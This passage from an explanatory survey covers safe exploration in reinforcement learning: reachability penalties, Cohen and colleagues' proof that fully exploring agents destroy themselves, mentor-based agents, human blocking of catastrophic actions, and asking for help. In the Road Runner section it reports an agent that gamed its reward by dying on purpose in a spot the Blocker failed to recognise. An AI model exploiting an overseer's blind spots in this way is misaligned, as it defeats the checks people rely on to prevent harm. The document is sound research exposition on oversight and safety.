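In the room with five cells, the vase can be intact or broken, so the robot can be alive in ten possible states. Breaking the vase makes five of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5β. Dying makes all ten unreachable, so the penalty is β. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid both without needing a list of hazards.

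These numbers depend on how the designer describes the room. If the description distinguishes nine patterns of broken pieces, there are 50 states, and breaking the vase makes 45 of them unreachable. The penalty rises from 0.5β to 0.9β, although the damage is the same. If the description leaves out the vase, breaking it incurs no penalty.

The agent also needs to compare the states it can reach with those it could have reached by doing nothing. If it compared them with the states it could reach at the start, a person eating an apple would count as a loss of reachable states, and the agent would have a reason to stop the person.

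A large enough reward can also outweigh the fixed penalty. With β = 20, the agent in the ledge example would still accept a risk of death of up to 37.5%. Raising β makes the agent more cautious, but also discourages harmless one-way moves.

### Testing in simulators

A simulator can reveal some of these failures before they do any damage, which is how the diabetes study found the problem with new patients. Designers can also make hazards much more common in the simulator than in reality, or give the simulated robot faulty sensors.

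Researchers can also vary the simulator's physics during training. In their simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious prior policies this way, changing properties such as the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. They raised the cost of an action when different versions of the simulator gave different results for it. The racing car's training simulator left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground, which the test simulator included, but the agent still stayed within its safety budget in the test.

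However, the omission affected how the car moved, and the agent could observe and learn that effect as it drove. A hazard that every version of the simulator leaves out causes no disagreement and so adds nothing to the cost.

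## Why trying everything ends in destruction, and exploring through a mentor

An agent that works alone can discover a hazard missing from its model and its simulators only by running into it. Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent explores enough to be certain of eventually behaving optimally in every possible environment, it also explores enough to destroy itself, unless destroying itself first becomes impossible. They propose letting a mentor do the exploring instead.

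### What the theorem assumes and concludes

The theorem covers environments far more general than a Markov decision process. What happens next may depend on the agent's whole history, and nothing resets the agent. The environment only has to be computable, meaning a computer could calculate its probabilities to any accuracy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the discounted average of future rewards, so a value of 1 means the maximum reward at every step from now on.

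An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, the gap between these two values only has to vanish on average over time. Both standards are modest because they ignore past mistakes. An agent in a trap where every action gives zero reward counts as optimal, since no other action would give more.

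The proof also assumes "no heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value approaching 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often if enough lower rewards come in between. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the value stays near 0.5 with γ = 0.99.

Under this assumption, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent will never again have recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the loss of access "incapacitation", though the word would not suit a program that only plays chess. They point out that mental hospitals treat even a pen as something a patient could use to destroy themselves,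 so an advanced agent with no means of self-destruction must have lost much of its normal freedom.

The conclusion is slightly weaker for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. Opportunities for destruction may continue forever, but they must become too rare to make up a steady share of the agent's time.

### The proof

Suppose an agent regularly comes to a ledge and can choose whether to cross it. Each crossing carries a 0.1% risk of death. The proof then runs as follows:

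1. Suppose the agent crosses n times and never again, although it keeps returning to the ledge.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one until crossing number n + 1, after which every reward is 1 forever. This environment is computable, and it fits everything the agent has seen.
3. The agent never makes that crossing, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the imagined one, it could reach a value of 1 by crossing, but it keeps a lower value because the real environment has no heaven.
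4. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the imagined environment, which contradicts the guarantee. It must cross again.
5. The argument works for every n, so the agent crosses infinitely often for as long as it lives. Its chance of surviving n crossings is 0.999^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from single actions to computable plans of any length. The agent must try every such plan infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. This holds even if the agent thinks heaven is unlikely, as long as it cannot rule heaven out. No number of failed attempts can rule it out, because the next attempt might work.

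The theorem does not limit how long the agent can survive. An agent that waits longer and longer between attempts could operate for a long time before an attempt destroys it.

### Which agents the theorem covers

The theorem concerns agents that seek reward and have one of these guarantees. Cohen and colleagues discuss three such agents. A Thompson sampling agent picks a possible environment at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if it were real, then picks again. BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, which explores with a probability that depends on expected information gain. All three try everything even in an environment that contains a heaven, so exploring for information does not exempt an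 agent from the theorem.

The theorem does not cover every curious agent, either. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau et al. define an agent that seeks only information, not reward. They report that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Avoiding traps serves its goal because a trapped agent may have little left to learn. BayesExp seeks information in the same way when it explores, but the theorem covers it because BayesExp is also guaranteed to find the best reward.

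The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that starts with suitable knowledge, because the proof assumes that the agent cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. If a designer tells the agent that falling into lava never leads to reward, or installs a shield that blocks the fall, the imagined environment in step 2 no longer forces the agent to try falling in. The curious agents that Burda and colleagues trained on Atari games are not guaranteed to be optimal, so the theorem does not predict whether they would survive.

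### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward according to its beliefs, so it may stop testing a possibility once success becomes too unlikely. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Martin and colleagues studied, behaves this way and is not asymptotically optimal.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives either 0 forever or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the second action always gives 0 and 1/4 that it gives 1 from the beginning, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting times.

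If the agent tries the second action once at the beginning and keeps to whichever action then looks better, its expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

Always choosing the first action has a value of 0.5, so the experiment is worthwhile. But suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and still receives nothing. The probability that it never pays has now risen to 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most

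(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455.

This is below 0.5, so the agent does better by never trying again. It accepts about a 1% chance that it is missing a reward twice as large as its current one. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot accept any such chance.

A Bayes-optimal agent also weighs danger against reward. If the first attempt had a probability q of ending all future rewards, its value would fall to 0.5875(1 − q), and the agent would refuse once q exceeded about 15%. But q is the agent's own estimate, so an agent that wrongly believed the action was harmless would still try it.

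### Mentee: leaving exploration to a mentor

In a forum post about the theorem, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one of the researchers summed up his attitude as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He recommends having a person or another trusted entity explore on the agent's behalf.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee on this principle. Mentee has beliefs about how the environment works and about how its mentor chooses actions. At each step, it either takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward or lets the mentor choose. The probability that it defers to the mentor is

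β = Σ [ 1 / (m²(m + 1)) ] × min( 1, ηV/m ).

The sum runs over every length m of a period of mentoring, and over every starting point from the present step back to m − 1 steps ago. V is the information Mentee expected to gain from that period when it began, and η sets how readily Mentee defers. With η = 0.1, a single mentored step with an expected gain of 2 units adds ½ × 0.2, or 10 percentage points, to the probability of deferring. Because periods that began earlier still count, the mentor has a chance to finish a useful sequence of actions before handing back control.

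With probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero, and the value of its policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of following the mentor. The proof assumes that Mentee's initial beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee gives no weight to the indefinitely distant future.

The first guarantee holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, measured as entropy. If it starts with 20 bits, mentoring can supply 1 bit at most 20 times on average, so Mentee eventually runs out of reasons to defer. By then, it can predict how much reward following the mentor would earn. If its own plans kept earning less, it would notice and change them.

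Neither guarantee rules out a fatal mistake. Mentee explores as safely as its mentor does, but it also acts on its own when it thinks it knows the best action. In the ledge example, a mentor who always stays in the safe room never shows Mentee what happens on the ledge. If Mentee underestimates the risk, it may cross to collect the larger reward. The second guarantee would still hold after a fall, because Mentee is compared with a mentor starting from Mentee's current position. A mentor starting in the lava would do no better.

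#### The grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid of walls, traps and reward dispensers. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. Once the agent entered a trap, it received a reward of −30 at every step forever. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and was at least five moves from the start. The mentor had the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee's initial beliefs included 15^100 possible mentors, because in each of the 100 cells the mentor might choose from any non-empty subset of the four directions.

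Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor, and more than Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee lost some reward because its deferrals declined slowly and because it took time to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

The comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were, so it provides little evidence about whether Mentee's rule for deferring is better than a simpler one. It does show that a mentor with no skill at finding rewards can be enough if it knows what to avoid.

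### Blocking dangerous actions

A mentor can also let the agent explore freely and step in only to stop a dangerous action. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee when the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less with the agent. They prefer Mentee in complex environments, where a mentor may never take a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger in time if the agent began it.

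*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested human blocking on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalized the agent for each attempt. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the rest of training. In each game, an agent without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes.

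| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 |

The researchers chose catastrophes that a last-moment change of action could prevent, so the overseer only needed to recognise imminent danger. But an early Blocker for Road Runner failed. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. After 16 million frames, it learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's training data, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

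The Blocker must also stay on permanently. When Saunders and colleagues penalised catastrophes without blocking them, the agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both its learning and its random choices, which suggests the agent was forgetting in the way Lipton and colleagues described.

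The main obstacle is human labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed as

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × number of catastrophes needed.

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. An agent that already knew how to avoid most catastrophes might attempt one only every 100,000 frames, and the same training would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, with falls from ledges counted as catastrophes, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year. A safer agent is therefore harder to supervise, since the overseer waits longer for each example. The researchers suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first and so attempt many dangerous actions while a person is there to block them. Curiosity would be useful here, provided that the overseer catches every dangerous action.

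Robotics researchers are now trying to reduce this labour. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes earlier systems that use novelty and risk to decide when a human should intervene, but notes that an operator generally still has to watch the robot and correct it. It proposes a second learning agent that decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control. A person can still take over if needed.

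### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

An agent can decide when it needs help, so that a person doesn't have to watch it constantly. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that can hand any decision to an advisor. The agent considers a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the advisor behaves. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might choose that action in the same state under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, it delegates.

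Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes a long-term optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent can come close to the best possible reward even if the advisor is mediocre most of the time. The bound on the agent's average loss compared with the best policy shrinks with the fourth root of 1 − γ, so halving the bound requires the agent to look about 16 times further ahead. The method works only if the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are all finite.

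Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many states and first prove a negative result. Suppose situations fall into many small groups, and knowing the safe action in one group reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks the mentor less and less often never asks about most groups, so it has to guess in them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over a long enough run these risks add up to near-certain catastrophe. This can happen even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

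To avoid this result, they assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. They also assume "local generalisation", meaning that advice about one situation remains nearly as safe in a similar one:

loss of safety from reusing advice ≤ L × distance between the situations.

The agent learns to predict what the mentor would do and usually follows its prediction. Before acting, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor what to do. Suppose L, the most the risk of catastrophe can change per unit of distance between situations, is 0.01. Then relying on a choice the mentor made half a unit away adds at most 0.5 percentage points to that risk.

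Plaut and colleagues later extended the method to agents that have to earn reward as well as survive. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and never resets. They compare it with a mentor that starts in the same state but then follows a separate path. If the mentor reaches a good region and the agent ends up in a trap, the agent's loss grows at every later step, unlike in Mentee's guarantee.

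Over T steps, both the number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow no faster than

T^( (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) ),

apart from constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The agent therefore asks about a smaller share of its decisions as time goes on, but the improvement is very slow when n is large:

| Dimensions n | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Increase in running time needed to halve that share |
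|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 3 | 18% | 256 times |
| 10 | 53% | About 4 million times |

These shares ignore the constants, so they show only how the bound scales. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations without error, and it must observe everything relevant about its state. They expect that starting with recorded data would greatly reduce the number of questions.

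The method has another drawback for a curious agent. The agent learns only by asking the mentor and acts alone only where it can reuse the mentor's advice, so it could satisfy the guarantee without discovering anything the mentor would not have found.

### When no mentor is available

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option to do nothing. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can do unlimited harm. The policy works well in a central, familiar situation, and its reward changes only gradually with distance from that situation.

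They prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is far from the familiar one, the agent cannot tell whether acting would help or cause a disaster, and it learns nothing by abstaining, so its best course is never to act.

Cautious learning can succeed between these extremes. Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where it has not already established that acting is harmful. If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step tends to zero. The bound becomes much weaker as the number of dimensions grows, as it does with asking for help.

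The agent must also have a safe way to do nothing. A robot standing in a room can usually stop safely, but a drone in mid-air or a car on a motorway cannot.

### When the mentor does not know the hazard

A mentor can supply knowledge that is missing from the agent's cost function, sensors or model. Kosoy points out that human knowledge is often partly intuitive, which makes it easier to pass on by example than as a formal rule. A mentor who walks around a vase protects it even if no one has told the agent that broken vases matter.

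A mentor may even protect an agent from a hazard that the mentor doesn't know about. For example, if the mentor always happens to walk on the carpet, an agent stays off the electrified floor tiles that look harmless while it explores through this mentor. So does an agent that asks for help at the edge of the carpet and copies the answer. A person who blocks only actions that look dangerous would let the agent step onto a tile. Mentee could also step onto one by itself if it expected a reward on the other side.

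If the mentor walks on the tiles, exploring through the mentor leads the agent into the hazard. Kosoy's theorem no longer applies, because it requires an advisor who never enters a trap. The agent may also treat stepping on a tile as safe because the advisor might do it. Plaut and colleagues' bounds still hold, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor is likely to die on the tiles eventually, the bounds allow the agent to be just as likely to die.

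Asking more often does not help, because the mentor gives the same answer each time. If the mentor happens to cross the tiles many times without an accident, the problem becomes harder to see, and the agent asks less often because the tiles have become familiar. Plaut and colleagues (2024) argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists it may be better to avoid the application.

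Cohen and colleagues suggest looking at how parents protect children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from most mistakes, and might break an arm but not a neck. The child can then explore without asking about every action. This too depends on what the parents know, since a parent who has never heard of lead poisoning will not remove old paint.

If neither the agent nor the mentor knows about a hazard, the agent may still learn from an accident that does not kill it. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a person who becomes more careful about food after a serious but nonfatal case of food poisoning. Their model does not yet include this kind of learning, which would help only with hazards that sometimes injure the agent without killing it.
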